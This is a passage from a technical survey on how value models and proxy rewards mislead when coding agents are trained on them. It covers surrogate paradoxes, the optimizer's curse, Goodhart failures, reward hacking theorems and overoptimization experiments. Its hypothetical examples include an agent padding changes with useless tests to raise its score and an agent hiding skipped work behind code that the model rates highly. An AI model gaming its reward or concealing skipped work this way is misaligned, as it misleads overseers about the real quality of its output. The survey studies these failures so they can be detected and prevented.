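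These assumptions cannot be tested with the two datasets. Athey and colleagues prove that the independence conditions have no testable implications when nobody observes the treatment and the outcome together. A developer with excellent records, a well-fitted model and a properly randomized comparison therefore still cannot tell from them whether the estimated effect is right. In *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), 26 experts from online platforms and universities broadly agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some experiments that run long enough to observe the long-term outcome.

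In practice, the assumptions often fail. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, present evidence that data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash violate both surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy can fail when a treatment continues after the early measurement, as treatments often do. For example, a new ranking algorithm that stays in place keeps affecting users in ways that their first weeks of behavior do not capture. A coding agent that keeps editing the same repository is also a continuing treatment.

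Violating one of these conditions doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. For example, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that conclusions from two weeks of data at Netflix agreed with those from two months about 95% of the time. The model's errors distort the comparison only to the extent that they differ between the two arms.

### Reading the whole change

Surrogacy should arguably hold for a value model whose input includes the entire change. If the agent does nothing after it submits, it can affect the next six months only through what it submitted. The model's input includes all of that, so the treatment seems to have no effect on the outcome that bypasses the surrogate.

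This argument rules out a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome, but *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) points out that surrogacy can still fail if an unmeasured factor, called a confounder, affects both the surrogate and the outcome. The team that maintains a repository is a likely confounder, because it influences both what a change looks like when submitted and how well people look after it later. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) makes the same point about user engagement and warns that ignoring the confounder leads to overestimates of the long-term effect.

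### The surrogate paradox

An action can worsen the outcome even when it improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a well-known case, a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, which are irregular heartbeats. Patients with more arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug reduced arrhythmias, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

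The paradox can arise in three ways. One is a harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate, such as the toxicity of a cancer drug that shrinks tumors. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* notes that a larger improvement in the surrogate can still predict longer survival if the toxicity is independent of the drug's effect on the tumor, but may bring no gain in survival if the toxicity grows in proportion to the benefit.

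Another is confounding, in which the surrogate goes with good outcomes without causing them.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that the paradox can occur even when the surrogate improves the outcome on average. This can happen when the treatment moves the surrogate in cases where doing so harms the outcome. Suppose that extra tests raise a change's chance of lasting by 40 percentage points in half of all repositories and lower it by 10 points in the other half, where the tests break whenever the interface is redesigned and developers then remove the change along with them. Extra tests then raise survival by 15 points on average. If a developer instructs an agent to add tests, and the agent adds them only in the second half because it already tests thoroughly in the first, the number of tests rises but survival falls by an average of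 5 points across all repositories.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists conditions that together rule the paradox out. Within each arm, higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes. The treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upward, or at least never downward. And among cases with the same value of the surrogate, those with the treatment must do at least as well as those without it:

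P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s) for all s

This inequality is weaker than Prentice's criterion, which requires the two sides to be equal, and it guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size. Developers can see at once whether a new agent's scores have shifted upward, but to check the inequality they need outcomes for changes made by the new agent, which they don't have.

### An agent that pads its tests

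An example shows how confounding affects a value model. Suppose that changes made by careful teams survive for six months 85% of the time and those made by careless teams 35% of the time, regardless of how many tests come with them. Careful teams also write more tests. The records contain 2,000 changes, and the value model's inputs include the tests but not the team.

| | Heavily tested | Lightly tested |
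|---|---|---|
| Changes from careful teams | 900 | 100 |
| Changes from careless teams | 100 | 900 |
| Careful teams' changes that survived | 765 | 85 |
| Careless teams' changes that survived | 35 | 315 |
| **Value model's prediction** | **0.80** | **0.40** |

The model's predictions are accurate for these records, in which heavily tested changes survived 80% of the time. A check on held-out changes from the same period would confirm this, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change the result.

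Suppose developers now train an agent that works for an even mix of careful and careless teams. At first it writes few tests, and the model scores its changes at 0.40. It learns in training to pad each change with tests, and the score rises to 0.80. But survival depends only on the team, so the survival rate stays at 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.60.

The model underrates the original changes by 0.20 and overrates the padded ones by 0.20, so the whole apparent gain of 0.40 comes from its errors. Comparability fails because heavily tested changes survive 80% of the time in the records but only 60% of the time when the agent writes them. Surrogacy also fails if the comparison includes changes that teams tested in their usual way, because the model gives the same prediction for a padded change, which has a 60% chance of surviving, and an ordinary heavily tested one, which has an 80% chance.

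Suppose padding also made the code slower to maintain and lowered survival by 5 points. The model would still estimate a gain of 40 points, which would be a full surrogate paradox. Athey and colleagues derive bounds on the true effect for yes-or-no outcomes when comparability may fail. In this example, padding completely determines the number of tests, so the bounds run from −1 to 1 and the scores can't be used to rule out any possible effect.

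Something very similar can happen without a learning agent. One of Sigerson and colleagues' experts described a platform that finds a correlation between engagement on day 7 and day 60. The platform then sends users a notification every seven days, which raises day-7 engagement but breaks the historical correlation with day 60. In Athey and colleagues' example, clicks on informative advertisements may predict purchases, but clicks on clickbait do not reflect interest in the product.

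Athey and colleagues suggest adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the website, which clickbait is less likely to raise. A coding team could similarly measure whether the tests catch planted bugs. This helps if padding the test suite leaves the new measurement unchanged. But if the value model rewards that measurement too, training encourages the agent to raise it in whatever way is easiest.

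Telling the model which team maintains the repository would solve the problem in this example. The model would then predict 0.85 or 0.35 regardless of the number of tests, so adding tests as padding would not raise the prediction. Real confounders are harder to record. For example, people who use a service heavily this week may still be using it next year because they have a lot of free time. Sigerson and colleagues' experts broadly expected this kind of bias in any index fitted to observational data.

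Some researchers have preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments. If developers had varied the number of tests at random across an even mix of teams, changes with many tests and changes with few would both have survived 60% of the time, and the model would have learned that the number of tests doesn't affect survival. But each such experiment has to run until its outcomes arrive, and fitting an index from experiments alone requires at least as many experiments as the index has components, which few organizations have. A smaller audited sample of changes padded with extra tests, followed for six months, would at least reveal the model's error.

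### Values that belong to the old policy

A value model can mislead even without confounding, because it predicts outcomes under the policies that produced the records, and training changes the policy.

Suppose that one policy π produced all the histories. A model fitted to them estimates π's action values Qπ(s, a), which assume that the agent goes on acting as π does after action a. The *policy improvement theorem*, a basic result in reinforcement learning, describes what developers can safely do with this. Let π′ be a new policy. If in every state the actions that π′ chooses have an average value at least as high as the old policy's,

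Σₐ π′(a | s) Qπ(s, a) ≥ Vπ(s) for all s

then π′ has an expected return at least as high as that of π from every state.

By the condition, following π′ for one step and then returning to π is at least as good as following π throughout. The same argument applies to the second step, then the third, and so on until π′ has replaced π entirely. So developers can improve on the old policy without knowing the value of the new one.

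However, the condition must hold in every state, including those after submission. Suppose the developers in the records fixed half of their bugs with a small patch, which survived 70% of the time, and the other half by restructuring the code. After 90% of the restructurings, they returned within a month to repair what the restructuring had broken. The change survived 90% of the time if they returned and 20% of the time if they did not. The value of restructuring was therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the small patch.

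An agent trained on these values learns to restructure. If it also returns to make repairs as often as the developers did, its changes survive 83% of the time, up from the old average of 76.5%, as the theorem predicts. If it never returns, they survive 20% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because not returning has a value of only 0.20 in a state that had a value of 0.83 under the old policy. But training that stops at submission doesn't teach the agent to return. When other people make the repairs, the prediction holds only if they maintain the agent's changes as well as they maintained the earlier ones.

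The old policy can also make a good action look bad. If the developers had returned only 10% of the time, restructuring would have been worth 0.27, and the agent would have learned to avoid it even though restructuring and then always returning would have led to a 90% survival rate.

The theorem assumes exact values, but a fitted model only estimates them. The difference in return between π′ and π equals the sum of the old policy's advantages, discounted if γ is below 1, over the states π′ reaches and the actions it takes there. The estimates therefore have to be accurate for those states and actions, and the records need enough examples of both. If the records contain no attempts to restructure a payment system, the model can still assign that action a value, but the theorem provides no assurance about it. The failure with padded tests had a different cause. The records contained plenty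 of heavily tested changes, but the state left out the team, so the model's output was not a true action value.

*One-step offline reinforcement learning* stays close to what the theorem supports. "Offline" means that the agent learns only from existing records. Developers fit the values of the old policy, then improve the policy once while keeping it near the recorded actions. Improving it again would require the new policy's values. Developers can wait another six months for its outcomes or estimate the values from the old records by bootstrapping, but then errors about rarely recorded actions can spread from one estimate to the next.

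Records often come from several policies. In *Seer* (2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues trained one value model on research sessions from agents that ran on different language models, then used it to help small agents choose what to search for and read. They labeled each step 0 if the session ended in a wrong answer, and γ raised to the number of steps remaining if it ended in a correct one. They caution that the scores rank histories by outcome and closeness to completion, and are not calibrated probabilities that a particular agent will succeed.

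Such a score can rank a history that is less likely to succeed above one that is more likely to, because the score is also higher when fewer steps remain. With a discount factor of 0.95, a history with a 90% chance of success and ten steps remaining scores 0.9 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.54, while one with a 60% chance and one step remaining scores 0.57. Ranking by this score, combined with a second model that predicted search results, still raised one small agent's accuracy from 13.6% to 41.7% on GAIA, a set of questions that require research with tools. In that system, the value model only chose among actions that an unchanged agent had proposed.

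### Cases that resolve early

Developers who want recent data will find that most recent cases with a known outcome are failures. They learn that a change has failed as soon as someone removes it, but must wait six months to learn that it has lasted that long.

Suppose an agent submits a batch of 100 changes at the start of each month. Developers remove five changes from each batch in each of its first six months, so 70% last. After nine months, the agent has submitted 900 changes. The four oldest batches have resolved, with 280 survivors and 120 removals. The five newer batches have had 75 removals so far, and the outcomes of their other 425 changes are still open.

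| How the developers treat the 425 open cases | Estimated survival |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 280 / 475 = 59% |
| Count them as successes | 705 / 900 = 78% |
| Use only the four oldest batches | 280 / 400 = 70% |

Using only the oldest batches gives the right answer here, but it discards everything from the past five months, including all the changes by the latest version of the agent. Survival analysis is a better method. It estimates the share of changes that survive each month among those that reached it, then multiplies the shares. Recent changes contribute to the months they have completed. In this example the product is 95/100 × 90/95 × … × 70/75, which is again 70%.

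This method assumes that the newer changes will go on to fail at the same rate as the older ones did. Similarly, Prentice noted that when a trial uses deaths in the first two years as a surrogate for deaths overall, the death rate after those two years must not depend on the treatment. If a new agent's defects tend to surface in month four, three months of data will make it look better than it is. An agent whose defects surface in the first week will look worse, even if the two have the same survival rate at six months.

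People's decisions also affect which cases get a long-term result. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms usually stop ordinary experiments early if the effects are very large in either direction, and are especially quick to stop clearly bad ones. The experiments that run long enough to test a surrogate are therefore mostly those with moderate or positive effects, so there is little evidence on how well the surrogate detects harm. The experts who decide which experiments continue may also use information that the surrogate leaves out. A coding team could create the same bias by accepting weak-looking changes only when a reviewer knows a good reason for them. The weak-looking changes it accepts would then survive unusually often, and a value model trained on its records would give too little weight to their apparent weaknesses.

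Some cases never resolve. When Zhou and colleagues trained their value model, they left out research sessions that ended in an error or ran out of time without an answer, although their measure of success counts an unanswered question as a failure. Suppose one search method is correct 80% of the time when it finishes but finishes only half the time, while another always finishes and is correct 60% of the time. Leaving out the unfinished sessions makes the first method look better, although its real success rate is only 40%.

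## Mathematical results on optimizing an imperfect value model

The value models in the previous section failed because they lacked a relevant input or because the agent no longer behaved as it had in the records. Choosing the option with the highest score introduces error even without these problems. Suppose a model's errors in scoring code changes average out to zero. Developers who always take the highest-scoring of several changes will still tend to take an overrated one, because overrating a change makes it more likely to score highest.

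### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens with any unbiased estimates. Let vᵢ be the true value of option i and uᵢ its score, and suppose each score is right on average, so that E[uᵢ | v] = vᵢ. Call the option with the highest score i* and the one with the highest true value j. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof:

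uᵢ* − vᵢ* ≥ uᵢ* − vⱼ ≥ uⱼ − vⱼ

The first step holds because no option is truly better than j, and the second because no option scores higher than i*. The last expression averages zero because the true values alone determine j, and j's score is unbiased. So, on average, the chosen option's score is at least as high as its true value, and usually higher.

With three equally good options and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winning score is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54. Differences in the options' true values reduce this overestimate, but slowly. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the winning score is still 0.54 too high on average, according to Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), which replaced the original paper's figure of 0.22.

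Suppose an agent writes 100 versions of a change and chooses the one the model scores highest. The versions' true values and the model's errors are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is the sum of a true value and an error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the highest score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Because true values and errors have the same spread, each accounts on average for half of a high score. The expected true value of the chosen version is therefore about 1.77.

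| Versions | Score of the chosen version | Its true value | True value of the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Selecting a version by its score is better than picking one at random, which gives an expected value of 0. But the selected version's expected value is only half its score, and the gap grows with the number of versions.

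Smith and Winkler recommend combining each score with a prior estimate. In this example, that halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change if the model is less reliable about some versions than others. Suppose a familiar kind of change scores 2 with an error variance of 1, and an unusual one scores 3 with an error variance of 3. The best estimates of their true values are 2 × 1/2 = 1 and 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, so the familiar change is the better choice.

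Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions for this correction should come from. A value model fitted to resolved histories can learn the correction from the outcomes. If its predictions are calibrated, so that changes with a prediction of 0.7 last 70% of the time, picking the highest prediction causes no disappointment on average. But the predictions must be calibrated for the candidates the developers choose from, not just for the resolved histories.

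### Errors with heavier tails

More selection always helped in the example above, but whether it helps in other cases depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function.

The next table compares two value models whose errors both have mean 0 and variance 3. One model's errors are normally distributed. The other model's errors exceed x in absolute value with probability 1/x³, for x ≥ 1. The true values are standard normal and independent of the errors.

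| Candidates with a score above | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 5.05 | 0.15 |

The two models have the same mean squared error, so comparing them on that measure would show no difference. With a low cutoff, the heavy-tailed model is slightly better. With a cutoff of 20, almost every candidate that passes under the heavy-tailed model does so because of an enormous error unrelated to its quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected true value of the candidates that pass falls back to the average of all candidates as the cutoff rises. If the errors are independent with light enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

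Developers often penalize a policy for moving away from the model it started from. They usually measure the distance by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an output. When the value model's errors are heavy-tailed, a small divergence does not guarantee that a higher score reflects higher true value. A policy can behave as before except that, with probability c/t, it produces an output that scores above t. This adds about c to its average score however large t is, but the divergence approaches zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues use this construction to show that a policy can reach any average score with almost no divergence and almost no gain in true value.

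A value model that predicts a probability can't make such errors, because its scores lie between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this form of failure. Strong selection can still make outcomes worse if the errors depend on the kind of change. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are good and have a 90% chance of lasting, one in 1,000 is misleading and has a 20% chance, and the rest are ordinary and have a 50% chance. The model scores good and ordinary changes correctly but gives misleading ones 0.99.

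| Changes to choose from | Average chance that the highest-scoring one lasts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 20% |

Selection mostly finds good changes when there are up to about 100 to choose from. With 1,000, the set contains at least one misleading change 63% of the time, and selection then picks a misleading one.

Errors in the score can limit what selection achieves even if they average zero at every level of true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true values are standard normal, and the score is exact unless the true value lies between −1 and 1, where the score has a normal error with a variance of 4. Very high scores come almost entirely from candidates in that range, so the average true value of those selected stays below 1 however high the cutoff is.

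Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two language reward models gave to tens of thousands of text samples and found the score distributions mostly consistent with light tails. They therefore suspect that dependence between errors and true values explains the overoptimization that other researchers have measured in training.

### Maximizing a learned Q-function

An agent that makes a series of choices can overestimate the value of each one. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post that shares its title with Smith and Winkler's paper, describes this for a decision tree. An analyst who picks the better-looking option in every branch, then averages the estimated values of those options over the branches, will overestimate the value of the whole tree, though the choices may still be sensible.

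Q-learning, a method that tries to learn the action values of the best possible policy, builds this kind of maximum into bootstrapping. It moves Q(s, a) toward

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions available in the next state. Suppose that state has two actions, each with a true value of 0.5, and the model independently rates each of them 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. At least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the maximum averages 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. Now suppose every earlier state also has two actions with fresh errors of this kind, both leading to the same next state. With γ = 1 and no rewards along the way, each step back adds another 0.05. After ten such maximizations the estimate averages 1.0, twice the true value.

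Estimating the values of a fixed policy avoids this bias because it averages over the policy's actions instead of taking the maximum. Developers who do maximize can use one model to choose the action and a second model, fitted to separate records, to estimate its value, so that the second model's random errors don't influence the choice. This doesn't remove errors that both models share, such as those caused by confounding in both sets of records.

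Smith and Winkler show that positive correlation between the errors in the options' estimated values reduces the expected disappointment. In their two-option example, the disappointment disappears when the correlation is perfect.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens.

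- *Regressional* failure is the optimizer's curse: the highest-scoring of 100 code changes is usually less durable than its score suggests.
- *Extremal* failure occurs when a relationship breaks down outside its usual range. If short functions lasted longer in the records, an agent may split its code into hundreds of one-line functions that nobody can maintain.
- *Causal* failure occurs when raising the score doesn't raise the outcome because the two were only correlated, as with the agent that padded its changes with tests.
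- *Adversarial* failure occurs when an agent with a different goal exploits the measure. An agent trained mainly to finish quickly might hide skipped work behind code that the value model rates highly.

The categories matter because their remedies differ. Shrinking the scores toward the average corrects the regressional error, but the developers wouldn't learn from it that padding with tests is useless.

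### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a substitute for the true reward, called a proxy, is completely safe to optimize. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J̃(π) its expected return under the proxy. The proxy is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

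J(π) > J(π′) and J̃(π′) > J̃(π)

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. With an unhackable proxy, no switch that raises the proxy return lowers the true return.

The paper's main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that the set includes some policy and all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. The set of all policies that may choose actions at random is one example. On such a set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. Potential-based shaping is safe because it preserves the ranking of policies.

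The condition is stricter than ranking every action correctly. Suppose an agent can submit change A, B or C, with true chances of lasting of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the value model scores them 1, 0.6 and 0, which is the right order. An agent that always submits B has a true success rate of 0.50 and a model score of 0.60. An agent that submits A 55% of the time and C 45% of the time has a true success rate and a model score of 0.55. The proxy is hackable because switching from the mixture to always submitting B raises the model score but lowers the true success rate.

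The theorem holds because expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions do not increase in the same direction, some change to their inputs raises one and lowers the other.

The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such an adjustment, or that the loss will be large. In the example, fully optimizing the value model still leads the agent to submit A, the best policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore defines reward hacking differently. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as the agent before training, and optimizing the proxy must produce a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. By this definition, the model that slightly overrates B isn't hackable.

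The results are also more favorable when developers compare only a finite list of policies, such as five versions of an agent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a result by Skalse and colleagues that in this case there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true objective. It adds a condition missing from the original, which is that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. Even when such a proxy exists, a value model fitted to old records may still not be unhackable.

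### Learned world models

Developers could train a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and use it to simulate the six months after submission instead of predicting the final outcome directly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to this case. A world model is exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment.

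The paper proves that, on any set of policies containing an open set, a world model is exploitable unless the model and the real environment rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This holds even if the set contains only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. The proof by Skalse and colleagues doesn't apply here because returns are not linear in a world model's transition probabilities. The paper's proof compares the gradients of the real and simulated returns, which show how each return responds to small changes in the policy. If the gradients always point in the same direction, the two rankings are identical. Otherwise, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. For finite lists of policies, the paper gives an example in which no interesting safe world model exists.

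A weaker guarantee is possible if developers can tolerate small reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and let δ be the largest difference between the real and predicted probability of any event at the next step. A reversal larger than ε, in which reality and the model each favor the opposite policy by more than ε, is impossible if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

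H(ε, δ) = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Suppose a change earns 1 for each day it remains in use, and the discount factor gives an effective horizon of 180 days. To rule out reversals of more than 18 discounted days, δ must be no larger than about 0.0006, so the model's probabilities for the next day could be wrong by at most 0.06 percentage points in any state. The bound is tight because some pairs of environments and models produce larger reversals as soon as the horizon exceeds the bound, though reversals may be much smaller for a typical pair.

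### Reward errors that do no harm

These theorems address whether a bad change of policy exists, but not which path training takes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes that path for policy-gradient training, which raises the probability of outputs that score above the current average. It shows that some errors in a proxy have little effect and others speed up training.

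A wrong score is generally harmless if it is still below the agent's average score at the start of training. For example, if a useless change should score 0.1 but scores 0.3, and the average is 0.5, training generally makes the change less likely with either score. Errors on outputs that the agent almost never produces also have little effect, because each output contributes to an update in proportion to its probability. But this is guaranteed only if the output's initial probability is exponentially small in the length of training, so for a long run the guarantee covers only extremely unlikely outputs.

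An error can help by lowering the score of a mediocre output. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyze, an output's logit, the number that determines its probability, changes at a rate of

probability × (reward − current average reward)

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 1%, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and the remaining outputs have a reward of −1 and a combined probability of 69%. The average reward is −0.44. The best output's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, while the mediocre output's grows at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast. The policy can therefore concentrate on the mediocre output and stay there for a long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, its logit slowly falls, and training moves directly toward the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this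 saves has no upper limit as the best output's initial probability approaches zero.

In this way, a value model that underrates common quick patches could help a coding agent learn a thorough fix that it rarely attempts. The same mechanism can harm learning if the model gives poor changes a middling score, even if it scores the best changes correctly.

Shang and colleagues confirmed part of this by training the language model Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could lead it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

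The proofs assume a single task, exact gradients rather than estimates from samples, and a policy whose logits are linear in fixed features of each output. The result about mediocre outputs also assumes that those features are unrelated across outputs. If the mediocre and best outputs have similar features, learning to produce one can help the policy learn to produce the other. None of the proofs covers an agent that receives rewards over many steps.

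Shang and colleagues also used the theory to adjust the usual accuracy score for reward models to ignore errors unlikely to do harm. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the adjusted score was usually better at predicting which reward model would train the best language model. But its correlation with the improvement in training stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### When the pessimistic results apply

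The value model that gives misleading changes a score of 0.99 is consistent with both the pessimistic and the mild results, and which result matters depends on how strongly the developers optimize the score. The model is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues because it scores an agent that always submits misleading changes higher than one that always submits good ones. If the agent produces a misleading change only once in 1,000 attempts, the error may hardly affect a short training run. Choosing the best of 100 changes raises the success rate from 54% to 83%, but choosing the best of 10,000 lowers it to 20%.

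The effect of more optimization also depends on the cause of the errors. Random errors from limited data are closer to the independent, light-tailed case, in which more selection keeps helping. The model's response to padded tests is a systematic error that the agent can trigger at any time. More optimization makes this error more common, and a penalty for moving away from the original policy limits this increase but does not prevent it.

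Developers can learn little about either point from average accuracy on old records. If one in 1,000 of the agent's changes is misleading, a sample of 3,000 changes would contain about three misleading ones. Training can make such changes more common long before that sample's outcomes are known.

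## Training experiments in which the true score is known

To find out whether training exploits a value model's errors, researchers need the true outcome of what the policy produces at each stage of training. They can't get this for outcomes that take six months, so they choose tasks in which a program or simulator computes the true score immediately. The policy trains only on a proxy, while the researchers record both scores to see when overoptimization begins.

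### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their proxies were reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they treated the "gold" score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a language model against each of the smaller reward models.

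They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved from the initial policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. These formulas fitted the gain R in the gold score:

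best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how much optimization initially raises the gold score, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that gain as d grows.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This gives

d\* = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β)

At twice this distance, the gain falls back to zero. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers. It returns to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers.

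For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d\* = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd\*

The gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance at which it peaks. This formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is a stricter test than fitting existing data.

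Larger proxies could be optimized further before the true score peaked. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of all sizes, while β fell as they grew. Because β appears in the exponent of the formula for the peak's location, a moderate decrease in β moves the peak a long way. With α = 1, lowering β from 1/2 to 1/3 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4.

More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data improved the proxies, but training four times on the same data did not. Increasing proxy size did not noticeably reduce the number of comparisons needed to pass this threshold, although Gao and colleagues warn that other internal results contradicted this finding. If the finding holds for value models, developers with a few hundred resolved outcomes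 can't compensate with a bigger model or longer training.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. Penalizing the policy for moving away from that point didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, so it worked like early stopping, though this may depend on the training settings. Early stopping works well if developers know where the peak is. Gao and colleagues found the peak by measuring the gold score, which developers can't do while they wait six months for outcomes.

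The optimizer's curse alone, with independent and normally distributed errors, would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the observed fall in the gold score to extremal failure, in which the proxy is inaccurate on answers unlike those it was trained on, such as much longer ones.

Refitting the proxy on the policy's latest answers should therefore help. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a newly fitted proxy for each, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

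k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Gao and colleagues' formula implies that the refits add βd log k to the true score, but they did not test this. Each refit needs new labels. If those labels were real outcomes that took six months to resolve, four stages would require three such waits.

### How much optimization the data support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule linking the peak to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model, a policy's expected gain over its starting point cannot exceed

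σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p the probability that a given answer is suitable for a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits. The first comes from requiring the policy to stay close to its starting point, which keeps it from concentrating much on the best answers and limits the gain to σ√(2K). The second comes from the data. The M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. In this model the data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of 2pM draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the average.

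Developers should therefore let K grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller K wastes information in the data, and a larger K risks overoptimization. Because the growth is logarithmic, additional data helps much less. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the data limit is about 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to 4.7σ, an increase of 12%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted height of the peak. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to provide the gold scores and fitted proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). They then used each proxy to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any number of answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and one in √M explained 80.3%. The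 data were not enough to distinguish between the first two, although √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

These experiments support the claim that returns to data diminish quickly. The rule for choosing K comes only from the theory, and Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. The theory doesn't explain why gold scores fall. Its proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, so further optimization against it stops helping but does no harm. A fitted model can do worse than this proxy, because it may give high scores to unfamiliar answers that the data don't cover, or better, because it can learn patterns that carry over from one answer to another.

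### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of reasoning rather than only the final answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways that developers label the steps. Some label whether the step itself is correct. Others sample several continuations from the step, called rollouts, and use the share that reach the correct final answer as the label. If six of eight rollouts succeed, the label is 0.75.

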